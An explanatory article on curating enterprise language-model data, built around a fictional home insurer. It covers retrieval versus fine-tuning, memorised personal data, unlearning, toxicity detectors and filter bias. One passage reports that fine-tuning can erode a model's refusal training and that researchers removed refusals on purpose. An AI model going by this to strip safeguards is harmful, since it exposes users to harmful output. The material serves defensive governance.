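# Data Curation for Enterprise Language Models: Toxic Text, Confidential Documents and the Limits of Clean Data

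## How company text shapes a language model's answers

Data curation means choosing, removing, rewriting and labelling the text that a language model trains on or can look up. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word (a "token"). Companies use language models to answer customers, draft letters and search their own files. An off-the-shelf model has little or no information about a particular company's prices, rules or house style, so companies supply their own text. The effect of that text depends a good deal on the stage at which they add it.

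Most of what a model has learned comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the developer trains it on trillions of tokens. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He et al., 2025) describes the usual sources as diverse websites, only some of them licensed. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples and changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) doesn't change the weights. Instead, software searches a document store for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers.

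Developers also fine-tune their own models before releasing them. One stage teaches a model to follow instructions. Another teaches it to refuse requests that the developer treats as harmful, using examples that pair such requests with replies like "Sorry, I can not assist you". These refusals depend on the same weights that a company later changes when it fine-tunes the model. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, point out that fine-tuning can also remove this training. Yu and colleagues removed it on purpose, by training models to make their refusals less likely. In most of their runs, the refusals held up best when the safety stage had been the last of four training stages. When a company fine-tunes a finished model, the developer's safety stage is no longer last, although training on ordinary company data is much milder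 than deliberately removing refusals.

### One sentence, two routes

The running example is a fictional home insurer that wants an assistant for its customers and claims staff. It has 1,000,000 retrievable passages from handbooks, policy wordings, letters and claims files, and 20,000 past customer chats for fine-tuning. The claims handbook contains the sentence "We do not cover damage from a burst water heater more than ten years old." An agent once pasted that sentence into a chat with a customer, Mrs Lindqvist, so both collections contain it.

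DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance from the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, describes the steps of retrieval. Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the handbook into chunks, passages short enough to index and retrieve separately. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The database stores each chunk with its embedding. A record in Azure AI Search, Microsoft's commercial search service, also holds keys identifying the chunk and its source document.

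When a customer asks, "My boiler tank burst, will you pay?", the same embedding model turns the question into numbers, and the search component picks the chunks whose stored numbers are closest. It can find the handbook sentence even though that sentence uses "water heater" and the customer said "boiler tank". The software then adds the chosen chunks to the question, often with an instruction to answer only from those sources, and sends the prompt to the model. The model writes that the insurer won't pay if the tank is more than ten years old. This process doesn't change the model, and the software repeats it for each new question.

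Some errors start when documents are prepared, long before anyone asks a question. If the software cuts the handbook every 500 characters, the words "We do not cover" may end up in one chunk and the mention of the water heater in the next. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a claims officer who is told that a policy covers damage from a burst geyser (the Indian term for a water heater) when it does not. One cause they list is a split that kept the exclusion out of the prompt. DSK recommends removing headers, footers and page numbers, then cutting the text into chunks that each hold a complete unit of meaning. Even with the right passage in the prompt, a model may rely on what it learned in training when the two conflict.

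Fine-tuning changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. The training software feeds the model the chat with Mrs Lindqvist and measures how much probability the model gave to each token the agent wrote. Where the probability was low, the software adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. It repeats this with the next chat, adjusting many of the same weights again. After 20,000 chats, the model may answer the boiler question correctly with no handbook in the prompt. It may also have learned Mrs Lindqvist's name, the agents' way of apologising and their habit of promising a call back.

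Researchers disagree about whether companies should use fine-tuning to teach a model facts. In *Position*, a Microsoft paper, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) say that fine-tuning embeds a company's knowledge more effectively than retrieval does. DSK quotes the opposite advice from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, which would use fine-tuning for answering style and attention to detail and keep knowledge in the documents. The second approach seems safer for an insurer, whatever the difference in accuracy. If the age limit rises from ten years to fifteen, someone can edit one line of the handbook and re-index it, but a fine-tuned model will keep producing "ten years" until someone retrains it.

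### What stays in the weights

Language models can repeat some of their fine-tuning text word for word. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned small models on a million sequences at a time, passing over each collection once. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model, given the first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly, and they excluded sequences that the model could already complete before fine-tuning. A model with 1.4 billion weights memorised 4.6% of sequences from the Enron company's emails, 4.1% from WildChat (a collection of people's conversations with chatbots) and 0.015% from general web text.

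Borkar and colleagues attribute the high rates for emails and chats largely to duplicated and templated text. Customer service chats are full of such text, including greetings, disclaimers and pasted handbook sentences. Much of what the insurer's model repeats would then be boilerplate, which matters little unless it contains a name or claim number. The percentages won't apply directly to 20,000 chats and a different model. Across models from 0.5 to 14 billion weights, memorisation also grew in proportion to the number of weights raised to a power between 0.39 and 0.83, so a model ten times larger would memorise roughly two and a half to seven times as much.

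A model can memorize personal details even when its task doesn't require them. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained models to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German hospital discharge reports. Patients' names appeared in the reports but not in the plans. The researchers then gave the models the text just before a name, plus its first letter. After fine-tuning, the number of names completed correctly by a one-billion-weight model rose from 25 to 91, though the number of different names stayed at 15. For an eight-billion-weight model, correct completions fell from 83 to 48. These counts are small and changed in opposite directions, so they don't support a forecast for the insurer. They do show that training a model to produce only the agent's reply doesn't guarantee that it will ignore the customer's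 name.

Filtering the data before fine-tuning helps reduce memorisation. Borkar and colleagues built a classifier that estimates, before the target model is fine-tuned, which sequences it will memorise. Removing the riskiest tenth of the WildChat data cut memorisation from 4.87% to 2.90%, so more than half of it remained, while removing a random tenth cut it only to 4.54%. In all their runs that removed a tenth of the data, accuracy on five standard tests changed by at most 1.7 points.

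### Taking text back out

Suppose Mrs Lindqvist asks the insurer to erase her data. Staff look up the keys for the chunks of her letters in the document store and send a delete request. In Microsoft's service, a background process then removes the records within minutes. If staff delete the source file first, an "orphan" copy can stay in the index and continue to turn up in searches. Caches and summaries also need clearing. An empty search result does not prove that the data has been erased. Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, found that some vector databases only hide a deleted entry, whose embedding can remain on disk and in backups.

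The store also allows different answers for different people. A claims officer may be allowed to read the claims in her own queue but not those in a colleague's. The search can enforce this if each chunk carries its document's access control list, the list of people and groups allowed to open it. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes copying those permissions into the index so that the search checks them at every query. Nobody can set such permissions for individual users inside the model itself, as DSK states.

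Her chat is much harder to withdraw from a tuned model, because no record in the weights corresponds to it. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods, most of which train the model further to make the unwanted text less likely. The goal is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the text. Yu and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the least demanding methods, which use only the text to be forgotten, can guarantee this. For two models trained on the same datasets in opposite orders, they proved in a simplified linear setting that identical unlearning steps drive the models apart exponentially in the number of steps. The two models therefore cannot both reach the one correct target, which is the model retrained without the text. Their experiments on language models with up to 14 billion weights showed the same kind of divergence.

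The proof doesn't cover methods that also use the data to be kept, and the insurer has that data. But tests of what unlearning leaves behind are discouraging. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) had full access to a model and recovered up to 97% of the invented postcodes it had supposedly forgotten. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) found that information about forgotten data remained readable in models' internal representations.

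The remaining option is retraining. Nobody would repeat pretraining over one chat, but the insurer can fine-tune the original model again on the other 19,999 chats if it still has a way to do so. OpenAI's customers are losing that ability. The company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing customers from 6 January 2027, though tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are built on. A customer who must remove a chat but can no longer retrain there can stop using the tuned model or start again elsewhere.

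The insurer has almost no say over pretraining data. DSK assumes that companies usually do not know what personal data their model contains. Outsiders often cannot check either, since only one of the three model families that Borkar and colleagues used has public pretraining data. A company can, however, choose its model. DSK notes that a smaller model may have memorised less personal data, and that it may be good enough where the model only has to put facts from the documents into words.

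### Three meanings of "clean"

People who ask for clean data may mean text without abuse, hatred or threats, text that is accurate and up to date, or text that the model's user is allowed to see. A document can easily meet one of these standards and fail another, as four cases from the insurer show.

| Document | Reader | Inoffensive | Correct | Reader may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old brochure promising cover for every water heater | Customer | Yes | No | Yes |
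| Current salary bands for claims staff | Customer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Current salary bands for claims staff | Personnel manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accurate record of a caller's insults | Officer handling the claim | No | Yes | Yes |

A filter for offensive language would pass the brochure and the salary bands, and it would flag the one document in the table that its reader needs. Correctness can change over time, and the brochure was presumably correct when the insurer printed it. Permission depends on the reader as well as the document, so the table lists the same salary bands twice, with a different reader each time.

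This is why fine-tuning fits badly with the third meaning. A search system can check who is asking, but training happens before anyone asks. Bhatt and colleagues use a similar personnel example and conclude that a company should give a tuned model only to people with access to every document in its training set. If the insurer's assistant will serve the public, a strict reading of that rule excludes nearly all of the 20,000 chats in their current form, because each contains someone's private information.

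### The order of work

Curation starts with an inventory of what text the insurer holds, who owns it and where the copies go. To handle erasure requests, the inventory has to map each customer to the chunks that mention them, and Darapaneni and colleagues say most companies do not keep such a map. The next step is screening. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the million passages would need about 2,800 hours, so software has to do the first pass. This software includes toxicity classifiers, which are models that score how likely a text is to be abusive. Staff then label each document with how confidential it is and who may read it. Rewriting comes after screening and labelling because some chats may not enter the training set. Editors take out names, correct the age limit for water heaters and make the agents' replies consistent in style. Finally, testers question the finished system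 to try to get something offensive, false or confidential out of it, and someone usually has to return to an earlier step to fix what they find.

Each chat deserves more care than each passage. Staff can delete a bad passage from the index the day someone notices it, but a bad chat keeps affecting the tuned model until the next training run, if there is one. Reading all 20,000 chats at five minutes each would take around 1,700 hours, roughly one person's working year. This is probably a better use of the insurer's human readers than sampling the million passages.

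## Finding and removing toxic text

Most of the insurer's million passages are about pipes, roofs and premiums. Abuse appears mainly in chats, letters and claims files, where people argue about money. To find it, staff decide what counts as toxic, label a sample by hand, choose a detector and set the score at which it flags a passage. They review the doubtful cases before deleting, rewriting or tagging anything.

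### What counts as toxic

*Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeats a common definition of toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that may make someone leave a conversation. Many complaints would meet this definition, including a furious letter to an insurer that did mishandle a claim. Definitions of hate speech are narrower, but they differ. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) tested detectors on four collections of labelled text. One doesn't count attacks on people for being male, white or heterosexual as hate speech. Another covers all protected groups but exempts replies that argue against hate.

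The insurer therefore needs its own categories, preferably each tied to an action. A threat goes to whoever handles staff safety. An agent's insult to a customer goes to the complaints team and stays out of the fine-tuning set, while a customer's insult to an agent may stay in the claims file with a tag. Swearing at an object, such as a boiler, needs no action. Because these rules depend on who is speaking, the software that splits a chat into passages must label each passage with the speaker's role.

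Software can sort text into some categories far better than others. Paschalides and colleagues measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged items that are bad) with recall (the share of bad items that the detector flags), and averaged it over the possible answers. Six "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of answers to a question, all scored above 0.92 at naming the group a text referred to, but none scored above 0.54 at naming the kind of abuse, such as a threat. The insurer can let software find abusive passages, but a person should decide which of them are threats.

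### Labelling a sample by hand

If 0.5% of the passages are toxic, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about five. That is too few to train or test a detector, so staff add passages from complaint files and passages with obvious insults. They keep the random sample separate, because only it can be used to estimate how common toxic text is.

Each passage needs more than one reader. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared individual raters of online news comments with the majority of the other raters. A single rater wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless comments that didn't contain "you" and 10% of those that contained it four or more times. At the 6% rate, one reader would wrongly flag about 60 harmless passages in the insurer's random sample of 1,000, which contains five toxic ones. Insurance text is mostly less ambiguous than news comments, so the real number should be lower,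 but a majority vote of three readers is still worth the time.

The number of labelled examples a detector needs depends on its type. A language model can work from written instructions alone. According to research summarised in *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026), a trained classifier needs about 100 labelled examples on average to match a language model used this way, but can need thousands to beat one at a yes-or-no question. For any detector, staff should set aside part of the sample for a final test and not use that part for tuning.

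### Three kinds of detector

| Detector | Cost of a million short texts | Main errors | Same verdict on a second run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Almost nothing | Flags innocent uses, misses misspellings and abuse in ordinary words | Always |
| Classifier on the company's own computers | Computing time | Much weaker on text unlike its training data | Yes, if nobody changes the file or software |
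| Language model with a written rubric | $120 with GPT-5.6 Luna, $1,177 with GPT-6 Sol | Vary widely between models | Usually, until the provider changes the model |

The prices come from Paschalides and colleagues' tests on single sentences, so the insurer's longer passages would cost several times more. Even then, the bill would be small compared with the cost of paying someone for the 2,800 hours needed to read everything. Price matters more to a developer who screens trillions of tokens for pretraining.

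Word lists work badly in online games because they match words without regard to context and players evade them with deliberate misspellings (Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen, 2025, *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats*). Lists also flag innocent text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran two published lists over ordinary web pages, and the five most common matches for one list included "married to" and "dykes". Such a list could flag a home insurer's documents, which routinely mention married couples and flood defences.

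Toxicity classifiers learn to score text from labelled examples. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen report that simple ones take under 10 milliseconds per message on an ordinary processor, compared with 700 to 1,100 for a language model accessed over the internet. Their main weakness is unfamiliar text. Paschalides and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small and widely used model, on comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. It scored at least 0.80 on other comments from the same collection but only 0.27 on sentences that researchers wrote to test hate-speech detectors. An insurer that downloads a classifier trained on social media should first test it on its own letters.

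Language models can flag toxic text without being trained for the task, but their mistakes differ widely from model to model. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested several models on the same 1,400 or so items, about half of them harmful. Of two small, older models, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. GPT-5.4-mini flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 19% of the harmful ones. Guard models, which developers train specifically for moderation, raised fewer false alarms on average than the general-purpose models, but two of the four missed 35% and 50% of the harmful items. Some of the harmless items were designed to look suspicious, so false alarms should be rarer on insurance letters.

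The word "you" can make a language model flag harmless text as toxic, which matters to a company with 20,000 chats. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22% of Yue and Vance's news comments as toxic, while only 7.6% were rated toxic by a majority of human raters. It wrongly flagged 12% of harmless comments without "you" and 51% of those that used the word four or more times. For example, it flagged a reply recommending that "you" read an awesome article, but passed it once the researchers had changed "you" to "they". All seven language models in the study had this tendency. However, Haiku didn't show it on conversations between people and chatbots, so it may not affect customer service chats either. Labelling a few hundred of the company's chats would show whether it does.

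A more detailed rubric doesn't reliably help. Paschalides and colleagues gave seven models, none of them GPT models, each collection's own definition of hate speech. The definition changed up to 28% of a model's decisions, but agreement with the human labels improved significantly in only 8 of 28 comparisons, fell in 8 and showed no clear change in 12. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that two other models' decisions about posts on the social network Bluesky mostly stayed the same as the instructions became more detailed. Consistent decisions can still be wrong, so staff should test every new version of the rubric on the labelled sample.

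Splitting a rubric into separate questions, such as "Does this target a group?" and "Is it abusive?", does not reliably improve detection. In 30 comparisons on three collections, it significantly raised F1 in 6 and lowered it in 11. It does record which question decided each case, which may help a reviewer.

Verdicts can also change when the text and rubric stay the same. Yue and Vance had Haiku label 60,668 comments a second time, and 2.4% of its verdicts changed. Hu's small models gave nearly identical results from run to run, but swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed the balance between false alarms and misses in 4 of 12 tests. A company that trains its own classifier can keep the exact model file. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) lists this as an advantage of small fine-tuned models, along with lower cost and faster answers. A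 company that uses a language model should at least save the model version, date and full rubric with each score.

### The closure of Perspective API

For years, many researchers and AI developers relied on Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text for toxicity. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

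*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann et al., 2026) surveyed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. It argues that researchers should build and govern their own measuring tools instead of relying on a company's. Jigsaw retrained the model without telling users, so results from different dates weren't comparable. Researchers turned the scores into yes-or-no labels with thresholds such as 0.7, often without reporting which threshold they had used. Some developers also used Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the finished models. If it wrongly filtered out a dialect, grading the model with the same tool couldn't reveal the mistake.

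Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw published an unusual amount about Perspective, so its faults are better documented than those of closed competitors. Its replacements also have faults. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, and its documentation warns that it scores swearing as toxic regardless of the writer's tone. OpenAI's moderation service uses a model name ending in "latest", so the company can change the model without changing the name. Guard models accept a written policy, so their definition of toxicity is only as good as that policy.

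Hartmann and colleagues advise new projects to use models with downloadable weights and clear version numbers, and to rely on human labels where possible. A company that has used Perspective should save its old scores, with their dates and thresholds, before the service closes. It can't reuse the old threshold with a new tool, because a score of 0.8 from one classifier doesn't mean the same as 0.8 from another.

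### Setting the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more toxic passages and also flags more harmless ones. Suppose the insurer chooses a threshold that gives its detector 90% recall and a false positive rate of 2%, meaning that it flags 2% of harmless passages. If 0.5% of the million passages are toxic, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
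| Harmless | 19,900 | 975,100 | 995,000 |
| Total | 24,400 | 975,600 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 4,500 divided by 24,400, or 18%. More than four in five flags are false because the collection holds 199 harmless passages for every toxic one. On a test set that was half toxic, the same detector would have a precision of 98%, and a vendor could honestly advertise that figure. Published results also tend to be worse where toxic text is rarer. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports a best F1 of 0.915 for hate speech, which made up half of its test set, and 0.674 for toxicity, which made up 8%. The two tasks differ in other ways, so rarity may explain only part of the gap.

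A stricter threshold might give 70% recall and a false positive rate of 0.5%. The detector would then flag 3,500 toxic passages and 4,975 harmless ones, raising precision to 41%. The insurer would miss another 1,000 toxic passages but avoid 14,925 false flags, about 15 for each extra miss. Hu expresses this kind of choice as a cost:

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

π is the share of text that is toxic, FA is the false positive rate, Miss is the share of toxic text that the detector misses, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. With the insurer's numbers, the two thresholds are equally good when λ is about 15, and the lower threshold is better when λ is higher. The lower threshold probably suits the fine-tuning chats, because mistakes there are harder to undo. The higher threshold may be good enough for the document store.

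A score of 0.9 shouldn't be read as a 90% chance that the text is toxic, because all six general-purpose models in Hu's study were overconfident. Hu reduced the error in their stated confidence by a factor of 2.8 to 6 by fitting one correction per model on labelled examples. The correction makes a threshold easier to interpret but doesn't change how the model ranks passages by likely toxicity.

The 500 missed passages are hard to find. Only one unflagged passage in about 1,950 is toxic, so a random check of 2,000 would find about one on average. Staff can estimate recall with fewer labels if they sample more heavily among passages just below the threshold and then correct for the uneven sampling. Yue and Vance use the same principle to choose which comments people should label.

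### What a second review changes

Reading all 24,400 flagged passages at ten seconds each would take about 68 hours. If reviewers recognised 95% of the toxic passages and wrongly confirmed 6% of the harmless ones, they would confirm 4,275 toxic passages and 1,194 harmless ones, raising precision from 18% to 78%. The 6% is the error rate of a single rater on comments without the word "you". Recall would fall from 90% to 85.5% because the reviewers would reject 225 toxic passages, and they would never see the 500 that the detector missed.

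That may be optimistic, since the detector had already misclassified the 19,900 harmless passages as toxic. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 20% of them, precision would be 52%. A language model could do the second reading instead, for about $29 at GPT-6 Sol's price for short texts, but it would help only where its mistakes differed from the first detector's.

To recover missed passages, reviewers also have to read some that scored just below the threshold. Paschalides and colleagues tried a version of this by sending GPT-6 Sol the texts that a fast decision model was least confident about. Results improved on all three collections. This approach depends on the first model being unsure when it is wrong. Hu set aside the half of the items each model was least confident about, as if for human review, and measured errors on the rest. The error rate fell from 17% to 8% for Gemma-2-9B, but only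 from 32% to 25% for OLMo-2-7B.

### Whose words disappear

Filters wrongly flag some kinds of text more often than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven filters to five samples of about 103,000 web pages each. They identified people named on the pages and looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. Their "post-colonial" group covers people from formerly colonised countries and some ethnic minorities in Western ones. They then measured the share of each group's mentions that each filter would remove.

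| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
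| Similarity to pages linked on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The first five filters look for harmful text, and most of them removed women more often than men. The profanity-check classifier removed mentions of Western women about four times as often as mentions of Western men, while Perspective showed almost no gap. Part of the difference comes from the subject matter. The Shutterstock list mostly matched sexual words, and the occupation that filters removed most often among Western women was "pornographic actor", which wasn't one of that group's five most common occupations. The study doesn't show how many of these removals were mistakes, but it suggests that a filter built around sexual words could remove a customer's report of sexual harassment as well as harassing text.

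Filters also differ in which harms they catch. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that FastText flagged. The last two filters in the table select for quality, keeping pages that resemble Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They are poor substitutes for a toxicity filter. The Wikipedia version kept about 85% of all sentences and roughly nine in ten of those that the other filters had flagged.

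These figures concern the people mentioned on the pages, not the people who wrote them. The best-known evidence about writers is older. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies from 2019 and 2021 in which toxicity classifiers disproportionately flagged African-American English, and others from 2021 that found the same for LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a 2021 analysis of C4, a large web dataset, that linked its filtering to the loss of words describing vulnerable groups. Scores also varied by language. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic, and another team got a score of 0.10 for an abusive Hindi word whose English equivalent scored 0.97.

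Those findings don't give an error rate for a detector the insurer might buy today, but the problem hasn't gone away. In Hu's 2026 tests, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both flagged a harmless sentence about coming out to one's parents. The insurer can check a detector for this problem by including letters written in dialect, in other languages and by second-language speakers in the labelled sample, then comparing false positive rates between groups.

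### Toxic text worth keeping

Deleting a toxic passage can destroy evidence. If a customer complains that a loss assessor made racist remarks, the letter will probably quote them, and the investigator needs to read the exact words. Harassment cases and records of threats raise the same problem. Staff can leave these passages in the document store and tag them with the type of abuse, the speaker and the people allowed to read them. The search can then exclude them from answers to the public. Tagging also makes mistakes easier to undo. In the first example above, the insurer would lose 1,194 harmless passages if it deleted everything its reviewers confirmed, but staff could restore those passages if they had only been tagged.

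Some abuse belongs in the fine-tuning set as well. A chat in which a customer swears and the agent calmly explains how to appeal is a good example of what the assistant should do. If staff remove every such chat, the model gets no company examples of how to answer an angry customer. Earlier research has also found that filtering toxic text from pretraining data makes a model worse at recognising toxicity. The training software can include the customer's message as context and train the model to produce only the agent's reply. Staff can leave out or rewrite chats in which the agent is abusive, so that the model doesn't learn to imitate the abuse.

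### Rewriting instead of deleting

Shao and colleagues built HSPD, a method for automatically rewriting toxic text before training a model on it. They prompted Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with three billion weights, to write a harmless version of each toxic text. A second model, with half a billion weights, helps steer the wording. The researchers fine-tuned this "toxic model" on the toxic texts, so it assigns high probabilities to the kinds of words they contain.

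Both models predict each next token. The software measures the distance δ between their predictions and converts it into a strength:

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

The strength α is 0 when the models agree and approaches 1 as they diverge. The software then finds the tokens that the toxic model favours most compared with the rewriter. The number it selects is α times the vocabulary size, with a minimum of ten and a maximum of half the vocabulary. To make each selected token less likely, it subtracts α|z| from the rewriter's raw score, where z is the toxic model's raw score for that token. It leaves the other scores unchanged so that the rewriter can still produce a sensible sentence.

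The software makes 18 versions of each text, three at each of six levels of randomness, and ranks them with this formula:

score = λ(1 − t) + (1 − λ)s

Here t is the toxicity score from Detoxify, and s is the similarity in meaning to the original, calculated by comparing embeddings. In the main experiments λ was 0.5. A version with toxicity 0.02 and similarity 0.80 would score 0.89, higher than the 0.82 for a more faithful version with toxicity 0.30 and similarity 0.94.

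To test the result, Shao and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 640 rewritten texts. They then gave each model prompts containing statements about social groups, many of them hateful, and generated 25 continuations per prompt. The toxicity column below shows the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Detoxify. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for another language model to predict, so a higher number suggests less fluent writing. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

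| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 → 0.18 | 17.5 → 21.5 | 31.8% → 30.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 → 0.16 | 7.5 → 18.4 | 40.9% → 38.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 → 0.13 | 10.7 → 25.0 | 39.3% → 35.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 → 0.20 | Not reported | 47.2% → 44.2% |

Toxicity fell sharply, including on prompts about disability, a subject the researchers had left out of the rewritten texts. On those prompts, GPT2-XL's toxicity fell from 0.40 to 0.19. But the models' writing became less fluent and more repetitive. GPT2-XL's measure of variety in three-word sequences fell by about half, from 0.46 to 0.22.

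The elaborate steering may not be necessary. It made a large difference for GPT2-XL, where rewriting with the prompt alone had reduced toxicity only to 0.48. For LLaMA2-7B, the prompt alone reduced toxicity to 0.25, and an older, simpler form of steering reduced it to 0.15, with slightly better fluency and MMLU accuracy than HSPD. Steering also had almost no effect when the rewriter was a larger model with seven billion weights. A company that uses a capable current model could reasonably start with a good prompt.

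Readers have two reasons to treat the toxicity figures with care. The researchers used Detoxify both to help choose the rewrites and to score the models trained on them, the same circularity that Hartmann and colleagues criticise in the use of Perspective. They also relied mainly on automatic measures of quality, and some of their own examples show what these can miss. One rewrite removed a slur but kept the claim that Jews were in charge. Another changed a writer's wish to stab the members of a family "one by one" into a wish to "intervene harshly".

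In a claims file, the second rewrite would hide a threat from the officer who needs to know about it, so the insurer should keep the original in the file and rewrite only the copy it uses for fine-tuning. An editor may be able to do this rewriting without software. If agents were abusive in 1% of the 20,000 chats, the editor would have 200 to rewrite, which would take about 17 hours at five minutes each.

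## How removing toxic text changes a model's output

Screening and rewriting training data usually reduce how much toxic text a model produces. But filtering can also make a model worse at recognising abuse, and in one experiment, models pretrained on more toxic text were easier to make polite afterwards. Nearly all of this evidence comes from pretraining, so only part of it applies to the insurer, which would be fine-tuning a finished model on 20,000 chats.

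### Filtering pretraining data

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion weights, on different selections of text. To test the effect of toxic text, they scored the documents in the C4 web dataset with Perspective API, removed those above a threshold, and pretrained a new model on the rest.

They then gave each model prompts designed to draw out toxic text and had Perspective score the continuations. They also fine-tuned the models on two tasks, recognising toxic text and answering questions. The table shows percentage changes compared with a model trained on all of C4.

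| Filter | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Perspective above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Perspective above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Perspective above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Perspective above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Word list | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% | Not reported |
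| Least toxic text removed | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but removed 39% of the text. The models got worse at recognising abuse at every filtering threshold. The largest drop, from 84.2 to 75.6, was on examples that people wrote to fool hate-speech detectors. The word list removed more text than Perspective did at a threshold of 0.7, but reduced toxic output by about the same amount. Removing the least toxic pages instead made the models better at recognising abuse, and Longpre and colleagues recommend this for developers who want a moderation tool.

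Perspective was used both to select the text for removal and to score the output, so the reductions in toxic output may be overstated. The drop in question-answering performance is also hard to interpret because the filtered models had less text to learn from. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) separated the effect of removing toxic text from the effect of training on less text, using very small models. Removing the 3.39% of sentences that were toxic or hateful slightly reduced performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences reduced performance equally but did not reduce bias as much. Having a larger model rewrite the toxic sentences reduced bias surprisingly little.

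When Longpre and colleagues removed low-quality pages from C4, models trained on the remaining text did better at most tasks but also produced more toxic text. This may be partly because well-written text can also be offensive. In another collection they studied, books scored high on quality but contained more profanity and sexual content than the other sources.

Developers still filter their training data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data before pretraining, then adding separate safety training. Longpre and colleagues measured toxic output before any safety training, so their results do not show whether filtering still helps after it.

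### Adding 4chan on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether toxic text in pretraining makes a model easier to detoxify later. They pretrained Olmo-1B, a small open model with about a billion weights, on a clean dataset called C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for toxic content. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and added 4chan posts to raise their share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. The mixtures ranged from 20 to 26 billion tokens, and they trained two models on each.

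The toxicity test used 3,000 prompts from each of two collections. ToxiGen contains toxic and harmless statements about 13 demographic groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts contains unfinished sentences that models tend to complete with toxic text. Perspective scored the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100.

Without further treatment, models trained on more 4chan data produced more toxic text. The ToxiGen score rose from 41.4 for the clean model to 49.5 for the model trained with 10% 4chan data. The clean model's score was already high, probably because many of the prompts are toxic and a model that has only been pretrained continues in the same tone. *No Safe Dose* (2026) similarly reports that image generators still produced some unsafe images when trained only on pictures that a filter had passed as safe.

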